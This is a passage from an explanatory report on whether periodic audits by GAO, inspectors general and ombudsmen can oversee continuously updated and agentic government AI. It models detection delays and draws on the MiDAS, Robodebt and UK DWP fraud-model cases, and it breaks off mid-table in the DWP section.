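# Whether periodic audits can supervise continuously updated and agentic government AI

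## How periodic audit works and why changing systems strain it

Government audit is the independent examination of how public bodies spend money, run programmes and use their powers. Most of it is periodic, meaning auditors examine a programme at intervals, or only once, and publish a report on what they found up to a cut-off date. It is also ex post, so auditors look at decisions after officials have made them. Legislatures rely heavily on this work because few elected members have the time or training to inspect an agency themselves.

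Agencies now use artificial intelligence for tasks from scoring benefit claims to summarising case files. Many of these systems change between one audit and the next. Some are AI agents, which pursue a goal through several steps, using tools or other software, without anyone approving each step. Whether periodic audits can supervise such systems depends mostly on how long a fault can run before an auditor looks at it and how long the auditor then needs to report.

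### Who does the auditing

The main audit office in the United States is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which Congress created in 1921 and which works for Congress. It takes on work when a law requires it, a committee asks for it, or its head, the Comptroller General, decides to. GAO's protocols for dealing with departments describe a broad right to see agency records, which GAO can enforce in court (GAO, 2019).

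Inspectors general, who are independent auditors and investigators within federal agencies, do similar work from the inside. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for much of the government, has one of the oldest offices of inspector general (OIGs). GSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) lists it among the 12 that began under the Inspector General Act in October 1978. In the six months to March 2026, GSA OIG issued 23 reports, on subjects ranging from catalogue prices to faulty security fixtures in federal buildings. An office of that size has to choose what to audit. GSA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2026 Audit Plan* bases that choice on the agency's goals, legal requirements, managers' concerns and the auditors' own view of the risks. Unless a law sets a date, a given piece of software may go unaudited for years, or may never be audited.

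Legislative committees read audit reports, question officials and press for changes. Britain follows a fixed sequence. The National Audit Office studies whether a department got value for money, the Committee of Public Accounts takes evidence from the officials responsible, and the government answers the committee's recommendations in writing. The UK government's *Parliamentary scrutiny of public spending* (2015) guides civil servants through each stage. HM Treasury's *Government response to the Committee of Public Accounts* (2026), published in August, answers recommendations on subjects including the asylum system and business regulation. The National Audit Office also publishes a tracker of every recommendation in its reports since April 2019.

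### The steps of an audit

GAO starts work on an audit when staff are available. According to GAO's *The Report Process*, the team then spends about three months on design, settling the questions and choosing a method that can support the findings. GAO sends the agency a notification letter with the subject, the questions and the likely locations of the work, and expects the agency to schedule an opening meeting within 14 days of a request.

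Auditors then gather evidence from records, data, interviews and sometimes visits to local offices. The professional rules are in GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book. The current revision covers performance audits (audits of how well a programme works, as opposed to its accounts) that began on or after 15 December 2025. Auditors must have enough suitable evidence to give their conclusions a reasonable basis. With an AI system, that will usually mean testing a sample of decisions from a chosen period.

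When the analysis is done, GAO holds an exit conference with the agency to confirm that the key facts are "current, correct, and complete". For a road-building programme, "current" is an easy word to satisfy. For software that a supplier can alter overnight, it is true on the day of the meeting, and a good part of the reporting time is still to come. GAO sends a draft and generally allows the agency 7 to 30 days to comment. It revises the draft, notes any disagreement in the text, and typically issues the report about 14 days after the comments arrive. The members of Congress who asked for the work may hold back public release for up to 30 days more. (Work that a law mandates becomes public at once.)

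Those periods add up to as much as 74 days between draft and publication, not counting the time to write the draft. Agencies often take longer. In a review of how the Defense Department handled 82 drafts between May and November 2024, GAO found that comments took 42 days on average and that 55% arrived after the 30-day deadline. One set took 182 days. Checks for classified material averaged 74 days, and GAO issued three reports without waiting for comments. The department mainly blamed the time its senior leaders needed for review. It is unusually large and secretive, so it is probably slower than most agencies. Even so, four months from the last evidence to the published report seems a moderate assumption.

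The delay gives the agency time to read the draft, correct factual errors and put its objections on record, after which the agency will find it hard to dismiss the final version as mistaken.

Follow-up, the last step, begins after publication. The law requires the agency to state what it has done or plans to do about each recommendation, and GAO tracks progress in a mostly public database. Neither GAO nor an inspector general can make an agency act. According to FedScoop, lawmaker Michael Baumgartner asked why the Department of Veterans Affairs had not carried out its inspector general's recommendations on a new health record system while it continued to install the system.

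### How AI systems slip out of the cycle

An audit finding describes a system as it was during the period the auditors examined. The finding remains useful only to the extent that the current system still resembles the one they audited.

Older government software mostly stayed the same between audits. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort government AI into five types: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. In a hand-coded system, people write the decision rules, which don't change until somebody edits them. This makes the system traceable, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that thousands of intersecting rules can be too many for anyone to follow, and that a rule's effect depends on the cases it is applied to. Their example is a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six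 months, which may shut out women on maternity leave. So a system's performance can change over time, or drift, because different people are applying, even if nobody has edited the code.

General-purpose models introduce another kind of change, the model update, which alters the underlying model, its instructions or its tools and can change how the system behaves. The supplier often makes these updates on its own timetable, and the agency may learn of them late or not at all. Auditors of chat tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs saw the tools change during the audit.

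Agents are hard to audit because their behaviour depends on what the model can access. The same model can do things with a case database and an email account that it cannot do in a bare chat window. If another office reorganises that database, the agent may start to act differently even though its model and instructions have not changed since auditors tested them. An auditor cannot judge a chain of twenty steps from the last one alone. The auditor needs a log (an automatic, time-stamped record of what the system received, did and produced), and someone must have turned on logging beforehand. Responsibility is also harder to assign. Rystrøm and colleagues describe an ongoing dispute among scholars over whether it should fall on the official who relied on an output, the agency that deployed the system or the vendor that built it.

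When staff use AI through ordinary office software, there may be no obvious system to audit. According to FedScoop, millions of federal employees have been using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under government-wide purchasing deals. If a caseworker reads a chatbot's summary of a file before deciding on it, AI has played a part in the decision. Yet an auditor who asks for the agency's list of decision systems may find no record of this, because on paper a person decided. Auditors begin by setting the scope of the audit, usually by naming a programme or a system, and this can miss such use altogether.

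### How long a fault can run

A small model shows how these gaps affect the detection delay, which is the time from when a fault starts to when an overseer learns of it. Suppose audits take place every *T* months, an audit catches the fault with probability *p*, and *L* months pass between gathering the evidence and issuing the report.

A fault that begins at a random moment has, on average, *T*/2 months to run before the next audit. If the auditors miss it, it runs for another *T* months until they try again. Catching it takes 1/*p* audits on average, so the fault survives 1/*p* − 1 extra intervals. Adding the pieces gives

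mean detection delay = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2) + *L*

With yearly audits and a four-month lag, the mean delay is 10 months if auditors never miss a fault and 22 months if each audit has a 50% chance of missing it. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and a fault causes errors in 2% of them that would otherwise have been right, it adds 20 wrong decisions a day, or roughly 600 a month.

| Months between audits | Chance of a catch | Mean delay in months | Wrong decisions by then |
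|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 10 | about 6,000 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 22 | about 13,200 |
| 3 | 1 | 5.5 | about 3,300 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 8.5 | about 5,100 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | about 2,700 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 | about 3,300 |

Auditing more often cannot by itself bring the delay below the reporting lag, *L*. An office that moved from yearly to monthly audits but kept its four-month reporting lag would still let through about 2,700 wrong decisions in the best case.

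Auditing more often also takes more effort, unless each audit is less thorough. Suppose the office splits one thorough yearly audit into four quarterly ones, each with a quarter of the work. If each audit's chance of catching the fault falls in proportion, from 100% to 25%, the mean delay rises from 10 months to 14.5. The quarterly audits shorten the delay only if each has more than a 40% chance of catching the fault. That may well be realistic for a crude fault that any sample would expose, but it is much less so for one that affects a small group of claimants.

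The lag creates a separate problem when systems change, because an update may replace the tested version before the audit is published. If updates arrive at random, once every *m* months on average, the chance that none arrives during a lag of *L* months is exp(−*L*/*m*). With a four-month lag and an update every three months on average, the tested version is still running at publication about 26% of the time. With monthly updates, the figure is 2%. The chance is at least 50% only if updates average about six months or more apart.

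Several assumptions carry these results, and some matter far more than others.

The delay formula considers only detection by the auditor, which is its largest omission. Claimants complain, journalists investigate, and the agency's own staff may notice a problem within days. The formula is irrelevant when any of them finds the problem before the auditor does.

The formula also treats each audit as an independent chance to find a fault. Auditors who run the same test every year will tend to miss the same fault every year. The true delay is then longer than the formula gives, and the fault may never be found. If an agency holds its changes back until the auditors have left, nearly a full interval passes before the next audit can catch a new fault, and the 10-month delay becomes 16 months.

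The lag is shorter for some people. Agency officials hear the main facts at the exit conference, and members of Congress who requested the work can ask GAO for preliminary findings at any point. Everyone else waits four months. The fault also continues until the agency fixes it. If that takes six months, the system will make another 3,600 wrong decisions.

Periodic audit also assumes that a fault remains until somebody finds it, but updates remove faults as well as introduce them. If a fault lasts three months on average, with lifetimes that vary at random, only about a quarter of such faults are still present at the next yearly audit. The rest are gone, though the people they harmed still have the wrong decision. An auditor who tests only the current version will miss these faults, and can reconstruct what happened only if the logs survive.

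The survival figures assume that updates arrive at random, which is generous, because if a supplier updates on a strict three-month schedule, no version outlives a four-month lag. But many updates change nothing relevant to the audit. If only one monthly update in four affects the behaviour under audit, the chance that the finding still describes the running system rises from 2% to 37%. Laws try to draw this distinction with the concept of a significant modification, a change large enough to make earlier tests or documents misleading, but they set the threshold in different places. An agency could also freeze the version until the report is out so that the findings still apply, but it would be running old software in the meantime.

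The survival formula applies only to findings about how a particular version behaves. A finding that the agency installs updates without testing them, or keeps no logs, stays true from one version to the next until the agency changes its practices.

### The argument over annual assessments

At a Washington conference in July 2026, Bill English, chief information officer and chief AI officer at GSA OIG, called for a shift "from static assessment to a continuous risk literacy". He also chairs the committee of chief information officers from all 70 or so inspector general offices, according to *Bill English*, a short MeriTalk profile. English argued that AI systems are not where they were weeks or months ago, and certainly not a year ago. MeriTalk reported him as saying that an agency relying on annual assessments alone is "in trouble".

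*Federal Agencies Need Continuous AI Oversight, GSA AI Chief Says* (Bordoloi, 2026) fairly summarised English's message as a call to move beyond periodic reviews. But he was discussing annual security assessments, which are narrower than the performance audits that GAO and inspectors general publish, and he said he did not want agencies to stop doing them. He drew on experience and gave no count of how often federal systems change. He also thought agents were overhyped and "not there yet" for complex decisions without human judgement, though he expected the government's position to look radically different within six months.

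The timing argument still supports him. He wants something close to continuous monitoring, which means standing checks on a running system, usually by the agency that uses it or the company that supplies it. A monitor that samples outputs every day has a *T* of one day and an *L* of perhaps a week, which no audit office can match.

The defense of audit concerns who does the checking. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) point out that a legislator can learn what an agency is doing in three ways: by looking directly, by asking the agency, or by listening to a knowledgeable outsider. Looking directly takes time and defeats much of the purpose of delegating. The agency has the best information but may be reluctant to share it. The outsider also has interests and may misrepresent what the agency did. They argue that the opportunity to mislead is always present,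 so the value of a report depends on whether its author has a motive to mislead. Legislators who cannot tell whether such a motive exists have in effect given up control, whatever their formal powers.

An agency that continuously monitors its own system is in effect reporting on itself. The people who chose the system also choose what the dashboard measures, where the alarm threshold sits and who gets the alerts. This can go wrong even if they are honest. If the team never thought to check error rates among claimants with irregular incomes, for example, the dashboard will look healthy even when those rates are high. Lupia and McCubbins conclude that legislators can still learn from people with mixed motives if institutions change those motives, and their model includes a penalty for lying. An auditor who may compare the dashboard with the underlying records imposes a penalty of that kind.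 Even a slow auditor can be useful, because the monitoring team has to behave as if somebody will check.

Suppose, as a hypothetical, that monitoring catches nine faults in ten within a week, and a perfect yearly audit catches the tenth after 10 months on average. The mean delay drops from 10 months to about 1.2, nearly all of it due to monitoring. But more than four fifths of the remaining wrong decisions come from the one fault in ten that the monitor missed. The audit's value then depends on finding the faults that the monitor misses, and an auditor who only rereads the monitor's figures will find very few of them.

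### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which legislators look for problems themselves, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which they wait for someone who knows about a problem to raise it. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) describes the fire-alarm kind as what happens when something has gone badly wrong in the executive branch, usually with news coverage. McCubbins and Schwartz thought that a legislature relying on alarms was being efficient, not neglecting its duty, because others do the monitoring and an agency that expects complaints has a reason to behave.

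A planned audit is like a patrol, in which the audit office routinely looks for problems on the legislature's behalf. An audit that a committee orders after a scandal is a response to an alarm. Relying on alarms has an obvious appeal for automated systems, because a claimant who loses a benefit knows about it that week, which is faster than any audit cycle.

But alarms miss problems too. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, review the theory and stress the interests of whoever sounds the alarm. Drawing on work by Canice Prendergast, they note that an agency's clients complain when it refuses them something but keep quiet when it grants it, even if it shouldn't have. A model update that starts approving ineligible claims could therefore run for a long time without drawing complaints. If people sound the alarm too often, nobody responds. In their own analysis,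 which is about elections, Cameron and Gordon find that alarms from political challengers inform voters only when voters can check them with almost no effort, because otherwise the accused calls them fake.

That last point also applies to AI. A claimant can rarely prove that software caused a wrong decision, and may not even know that software was involved when a chatbot has written a summary. If there are no logs, or no auditor with the power to demand them, the agency can easily dismiss the complaint.

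Some evidence suggests that oversight after the event changes conduct as well as recording it. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, found that agency infractions were 18.5% less likely to recur when they had been the subject of a congressional hearing. The effect is modest, and it concerns the behaviour of officials, who remember being questioned. It may extend to a fault that a supplier's next update could reintroduce, but that depends on whether those officials control the update.

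Auditors could try to combine speed and independence through continuous auditing, in which they run the standing checks themselves. South Africa's audit office attempted something close to this with pandemic relief spending. But auditors' independence can't be assumed either. Government Executive reported in 2026 that most newly confirmed inspectors general had worked in the first or second Trump administration, which oversight advocates regard as a threat to the offices' independence. The Justice Department's new inspector general, Don Berthiaume, is an exception who made his career in inspector general offices. If legislators come to doubt an inspector general's motives, they again face the problem Lupia and McCubbins described, which faster reporting would not solve.

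## Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system: harm before oversight acted

Two benefit systems from the 2010s offer a fair test of the delay argument. Michigan used MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud between 2013 and 2015. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, ran from 2015 to 2019. Both systems worked mostly by fixed rules, and no supplier was updating a model, so an auditor's finding from one year would still have held the next. Periodic audit did badly in both cases, for different reasons, even though these conditions should have suited it.

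### Michigan: the auditor arrived late

MiDAS decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. It produced roughly 50,000 fraud cases involving about 40,000 people between October 2013 and August 2015, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The program reached the fraud finding on its own in more than 20,000 of those cases, and staff had some involvement in about 28,000 others that it identified.

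The agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015. The state's Auditor General reported on MiDAS in April 2016, eight months after the automatic findings stopped and 30 months after they began. FOX 17, in *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), reported that the auditors wanted the agency to better explain to people why it had accused them. The station had already been broadcasting stories for a year about innocent people fined tens of thousands of dollars.

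The state then rechecked the findings. *State review* (Michigan Public, 2016) reported in December 2016 that 93% of those checked so far were wrong. The agency spent that year on the fully automatic cases, so the figure presumably describes them. By May 2017 it had also rechecked 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. If each rate held across its whole group, about 32,000 of the roughly 48,000 findings were wrong, or two in three.

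A reversal did not always mean the claimant had done nothing wrong. In 72% of the reversals among staff-involved cases, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a quarter, which made people appear to have worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The agency now reverses such findings unless the employer supplies a weekly breakdown of wages, which it often struggles to get. Some of those claimants may have been working, but the state had too little evidence to call them frauds.

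Faster auditing would have helped. Reliable yearly audits, with the average delay of 10 months estimated earlier, would have produced a report in August 2014. That report could have prevented about 27,000 fraud findings, if MiDAS produced them at a steady rate and the agency had stopped them at once. Rechecking ten automatic findings at random would have been enough to reveal the problem, since about nine would probably have been wrong.

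### How Robodebt turned a year's pay into a debt

Averaging was also the central fault in Robodebt. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran Australia's welfare payments, paid people according to their income in each fortnight, but the tax office normally held only a yearly total from each employer. DHS had long compared the two sets of records, which produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the roughly 20,000 that looked riskiest and could require employers to provide payroll records. DHS guidelines allowed them to average a yearly figure only as a last resort.

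From July 2015, DHS stopped asking employers what recipients had earned and left recipients to prove it themselves, sometimes for income from five or six years earlier. If recipients replied only in part or not at all, DHS filled the gaps with averaged income. Staff did this by hand until an online system, the Online Compliance Intervention, took over in 2016.

Suppose a casual worker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, for a total of $26,000 a year. The worker claims benefit only in the empty fortnights and truthfully reports no income. For simplicity, suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100. The worker has received the right amount and owes nothing.

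The averaging method divides $26,000 by 26 and assigns $1,000 of income to every fortnight, including the empty ones. On that figure the benefit should have been

$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

The system therefore infers an overpayment of $450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of $5,850.

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes a similar real case. Mr S, a casual security guard, said he had claimed benefit only when he had no work. He accepted the tax office's figure online because the yearly total was correct, and received a debt of $3,777.43. His employer had closed and he had no payslips. DHS cut the debt to zero after he supplied more detail.

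Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. Under the same made-up rules, someone on benefits who earns $200 one fortnight and nothing the next should lose $50. Averaging counts this as $100 each fortnight, so the person loses nothing. The method works only for people with steady pay, who are not the typical users of a safety net. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, noted in Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

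### How far the debts had grown at each date

The government's figures for each phase count reviews (cases that DHS opened), some of which ended without a debt. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 online reviews before 2017, 681,292 in the phase that began early that year and 247,459 in the phase that began in October 2018. Glenn reports that DHS sent debt notices from the online system to 126,571 people in 2016. The final totals come from a Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*.

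| Date | Event | Scale by then |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Staff start averaging by hand | 100,000 cases chosen for this phase |
| July 2016 | Online system starts with a small group | About 1,000 online cases |
| December 2016 | Full rollout has run since September | 220,439 online reviews; 126,571 people with debt notices |
| April 2017 | Ombudsman's report | Slightly more than in December, with averaging partly suspended since February |
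| October 2018 | Last phase starts | Roughly 900,000 online reviews |
| November 2019 | Government concedes a Federal Court case and stops relying on averaging alone | About 1.15 million online reviews; $1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people |
| 2020 | Government settles a class action and cuts averaged debts to zero | No further debts of this kind |
| July 2023 | Royal Commission reports | No further debts of this kind |

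A court challenge ended Robodebt. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the government that aspects of averaging broke social security law. According to Carney (2020), the government conceded on 18 November that it could not defend a test case brought by Deanna Amato, and abandoned the scheme the next morning. By then it had pursued about 381,000 people for almost $752 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported more than three and a half years after the scheme ended.

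The Ombudsman's report was much earlier. Only about a fifth of the online reviews took place before 2017. The 126,571 people with debt notices in 2016 were equal to 29% of the final 433,000, though the two counts do not cover exactly the same group. By either measure, most of the harm came after an independent office had examined the scheme and published its conclusions.

### An early review that left out the law

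The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies and can start an inquiry without being asked. Acting Ombudsman Richard Glenn published his Robodebt report on 10 April 2017, about seven months after the scheme's full rollout, and few audit offices would have reported sooner.

The report was also useful on the matters it covered. Glenn found that the first letters omitted the helpline number and did not make clear that averaging could increase a debt. He thought it unfair to expect people to find payslips from six or seven years earlier, when the tax office told people with simple tax affairs to keep records for two. DHS had already changed its letters, started accepting bank statements as evidence and, in many cases, stopped automatically adding its 10% recovery fee. Glenn suggested that DHS recheck a sizeable sample of debts, and recommended a full evaluation before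 it expanded the system.

Glenn did not address whether DHS could lawfully demand money based on averaged income alone, even though his own appendix explains that the law tests income fortnight by fortnight and that tax office data usually lack that detail. The appendix also quotes a DHS guideline that required evidence that "a legally recoverable debt exists". Glenn did raise a legal doubt about the automatic recovery fee, which he said only the courts could settle.

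He was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS". The invented $5,850 debt would pass that test, because its arithmetic is correct given the averaged income.

Elsewhere, in a passage on whether the system could handle leave pay, allowances and similar income, he wrote that its rules "accurately capture the legislative and policy requirements". The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) cites the same page for a broader conclusion, that the scheme was operating consistently with legislation and policy. If an anti-corruption body could read it that way nine years later, a department under attack in 2017 had strong reason to do the same. The Royal Commission found that his report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

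The Ombudsman relied heavily on what the agencies told him. His staff investigated individual complaints, met welfare groups, visited DHS and read its documents, but the most damaging document came from the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. In 2014 one of its lawyers had advised that a debt from averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The Royal Commission found that officials did not mention this advice when they met the Ombudsman's staff in January 2017. The department later supplied it together with new, incorrect advice, and falsely said that the scheme had changed since 2014 to address the concern.

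The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It applied the civil standard of proof and found too little admissible evidence for a prosecution. (The Royal Commission had made a similar finding about another official, whom the National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared of corrupt conduct.)

Deception therefore explains only part of the failure. Glenn, the Ombudsman, received the 2014 advice before he reported, and the Royal Commission thought he should have doubted the scheme's lawfulness and sought outside legal advice. Although an auditor needs the agency's data to measure an error rate, checking whether averaging is lawful requires only the statute and an honest description of the method, and Glenn had both.

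Two years later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) examined whether DHS had carried out the eight recommendations from 2017 and reported "significant progress". The scheme collapsed about seven months afterwards. Groves (2025) notes that the Royal Commission heavily criticised both inquiries. Follow-up reviews easily repeat an earlier report's omissions because they measure the agency against that report. In the delay formula, the chance that a review would catch the legal fault was close to zero both times, so monthly reviews would have made no difference.

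Officials went to some trouble to keep Robodebt's legal problem from the Ombudsman, which suggests that they expected an adverse finding to matter. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the commission regarded his inquiry as one of the best chances to end the scheme. A finding of illegality might still have changed nothing, because an Ombudsman can only recommend, and ministers had a large savings target and a public position to defend.

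### Warnings from staff, claimants and the tribunal

Several people noticed the problem before the Ombudsman reported. In early 2016, months before the online system started, DHS compliance officer Colleen Taylor told her supervisor and others that the process could not gather the information it needed to calculate debts properly.

Complaints to the Ombudsman rose in late 2016. His office told the Parliament of Australia that it received 331 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017, a small number compared with 126,571 debt notices. DHS said it had received complaints equal to less than 1% of the letters it had sent, which could have looked like a sign of success.

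The complaint count was low partly because of how DHS kept records. Glenn thought that reassessments had resolved many people's problems without anyone logging a complaint. One woman, Ms C, emailed the Minister for Social Services to say that she had lost her job because of the stress and was having suicidal thoughts. DHS apparently did not treat her email as a complaint either. A manual reassessment later cut her debt from $4,386.09 to $507.55.

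Many other people never replied, including about 60% of those DHS tried to contact in a 2015 pilot, far more than it had assumed. Some letters went to old addresses, and people learned of a debt only when a collection agency demanded payment. Fire-alarm oversight depends on affected people knowing that something has happened. Under Robodebt, DHS averaged the income of people who did not reply, so those least likely to raise an alarm were among the most likely to receive a wrong debt.

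People complained about confusing letters, long waits on the phone and payslips they could not find, because those were the parts of the system they could see. Few were in a position to object that DHS lacked legal authority for the debt. Glenn based the scope of his inquiry on the complaints his office received, which was a sensible way to find out what was hurting people, but it meant the inquiry was mostly about service.

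Appeals were more informative, because a tribunal has to decide whether a debt is legally valid. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which independently reviewed federal decisions, began to question debts calculated by averaging in 2016. It did so in at least 424 cases over the life of the scheme, according to a minister's account in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports 431 such cases and 114 others in which the tribunal accepted averaging. In those 114 cases, the tribunal did not consider the statutory provisions that might make averaging unlawful.

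On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, then a member of the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. This was a month before the Ombudsman's report and 32 months before the government conceded.

DHS could have changed its policy or sought a higher ruling by appealing. It did neither and kept averaging other people's income. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted in evidence that she had never read a key 2017 ruling. Because DHS didn't appeal and the public couldn't readily access first-level decisions, hundreds of tribunal findings affected only the individual cases.

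### What a dashboard would have shown

In its 2015 pilot, DHS recorded that 69.6% of cases led to a debt, that the average debt was $2,546.21, and that only about 2% of people appealed, which was below the normal rate. A live dashboard of those figures would have looked encouraging for months. Overstated debts would have made it look even better, since a false debt of $5,850 raises both the number of debts and their average size.

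Continuous monitoring would probably have detected the practical problems, because call volumes, waiting times and unanswered letters would have changed within weeks of the rollout. But the obvious fixes would have been a clearer letter and more phone staff. DHS made fixes of that kind in early 2017 and continued the scheme.

To find the deeper fault, DHS needed to recalculate a sample of debts from actual fortnightly pay and compare them with the averaged debts. It had done something like this in 2014, before the scheme started, and just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the manual calculation. That figure does not show how large the errors were or how many favoured the recipient, but it should have stopped anyone from relying on the method. When Glenn later asked whether DHS had modelled how often debts would be too high or too low, DHS said it had not.

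In five of the complaints that Glenn described, debts fell by between 79% and 100% when DHS reassessed them using better information. These cases came from people who complained, so they can't be taken to represent everyone with a debt. A running record of each debt before and after reassessment would have shown by the end of 2016 whether such reductions were common. DHS had the data to keep one but little reason to find out.

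To settle whether Robodebt was lawful, someone had to read the statute and be independent enough to report the result, which is a job for a periodic audit. A dashboard could not have settled it, because an unlawful practice can produce perfectly stable figures. One careful reading would have been enough, because DHS relied on averaging until 2019 even as it kept changing the scheme's name, letters and screens.

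The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed remedies for several of these gaps. It recommended that the government consider having a body monitor and audit automated decisions, covering their technical side, fairness and ease of use. It also recommended a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission writes that the government has since carried out the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. That duty makes deception riskier, but an Ombudsman still has to think of the right question. The recommendations on appeals would have helped more in March 2017. They call for departments to identify tribunal decisions with wide legal consequences and bring them to senior officials' attention, which would have put Carney's reasoning in front of the people running Robodebt before most of its debts existed.

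## Yearly reporting on the UK benefits department's fraud model

The Ombudsman examined Robodebt twice in two years and missed the legal fault both times. Periodic oversight should work better when the same bodies review the same system every year and its operator has to answer them in public. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has been under roughly this kind of oversight since it began using machine learning to flag possible fraud in Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The National Audit Office audits DWP's accounts each year, and the Public Accounts Committee examines the results.

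### From a score to a decision

People waiting for their first Universal Credit payment can ask for an advance, a repayable sum worth up to that first payment. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion in total. Online applications had attracted fraud. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, recalled an audit estimate of about 100,000 fraudulent requests in 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million. (Peter Schofield is DWP's permanent secretary, its most senior official.)

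DWP has used the model in live service since May 2022 as one of several new controls, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). DWP trained it on the outcomes of past requests for Universal Credit advances. It gives each new request a probability of fraud, and if that is above a set threshold, DWP pauses the payment and refers the request to a caseworker. The claimant has to find extra evidence, and the caseworker approves or rejects the advance. A rejection does not end the Universal Credit claim or stop the person from asking for another advance.

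Caseworkers see no score, and DWP does not tell them which cases came from the model. It mixes in a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, partly so that caseworkers can't assume every case in front of them is suspect. The sample also gives DWP a benchmark. In 2024-25, caseworkers rejected flagged requests 2.9 times as often as requests in a random sample, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), its published fairness assessment. (DWP built that sample from low- and high-risk requests "in equal proportions", which must mean the same fraction of each. A half-and-half mix could never give a ratio above 2.)

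The share of recognisable fraud the model catches is therefore 2.9 times the share of requests it flags. If it flagged 2% of requests, it would catch about 6% of the fraud. DWP does not publish the share it actually flags. The National Audit Office put the savings at £4.4 million over three years and noted that DWP had no estimate of the model's cost. Schofield told the committee that caseworkers had rejected about 7,000 flagged requests in that time. DWP's better argument for the model is that checking a few risky requests spares other claimants an appointment, which DWP used to require of everyone before it paid an advance.

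### Three years of asking for the results

The National Audit Office (NAO) raised questions about the model early on, in one of its yearly reports on the accounts of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* described a fairness analysis that took place weekly at the time, but outsiders saw none of it. In DWP's written answer *Universal Credit*, a minister had ruled out publishing results from the trials because fraudsters might use them.

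The committee asked DWP to report to Parliament every year on how its data analytics affected vulnerable claimants and people with protected characteristics (traits such as age, race and disability that British equality law covers). DWP ran a fairness analysis in February 2024, but its annual report for 2023-24 gave Parliament only the conclusion that the results raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination, unfair treatment or detrimental impact on customers". The legal charity Public Law Project called this weak compliance in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*.

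The charity obtained the 11-page analysis late in 2024 through a freedom-of-information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that DWP had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Whether those disparities were an "immediate concern" is a matter of judgement, but an MP who had read only the annual report would not have known about them.

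In January 2025 the committee asked for the results again, "in confidence if necessary", as The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reported. DWP briefed members privately in June. On 17 July, a week after its 2024-25 annual report, it published a full assessment for the first time. The audit office reported on the model in October. In December, Schofield gave the committee the number of rejections and DWP published an official transparency record. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 17 fields in that record where DWP had withheld the details.

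### Who the model flagged

DWP used two ratios in the 2025 assessment. One compares how often the model flagged requests from a group with how often it flagged those from a comparison group, normally the largest. The other compares how often caseworkers rejected the flagged requests from each group, which DWP counts as correct referrals. DWP describes a ratio outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 as "notable". It counted one request per person to keep frequent applicants from dominating the results.

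| Group | Compared with | Chance of a flag | Chance that a flagged request was rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
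| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

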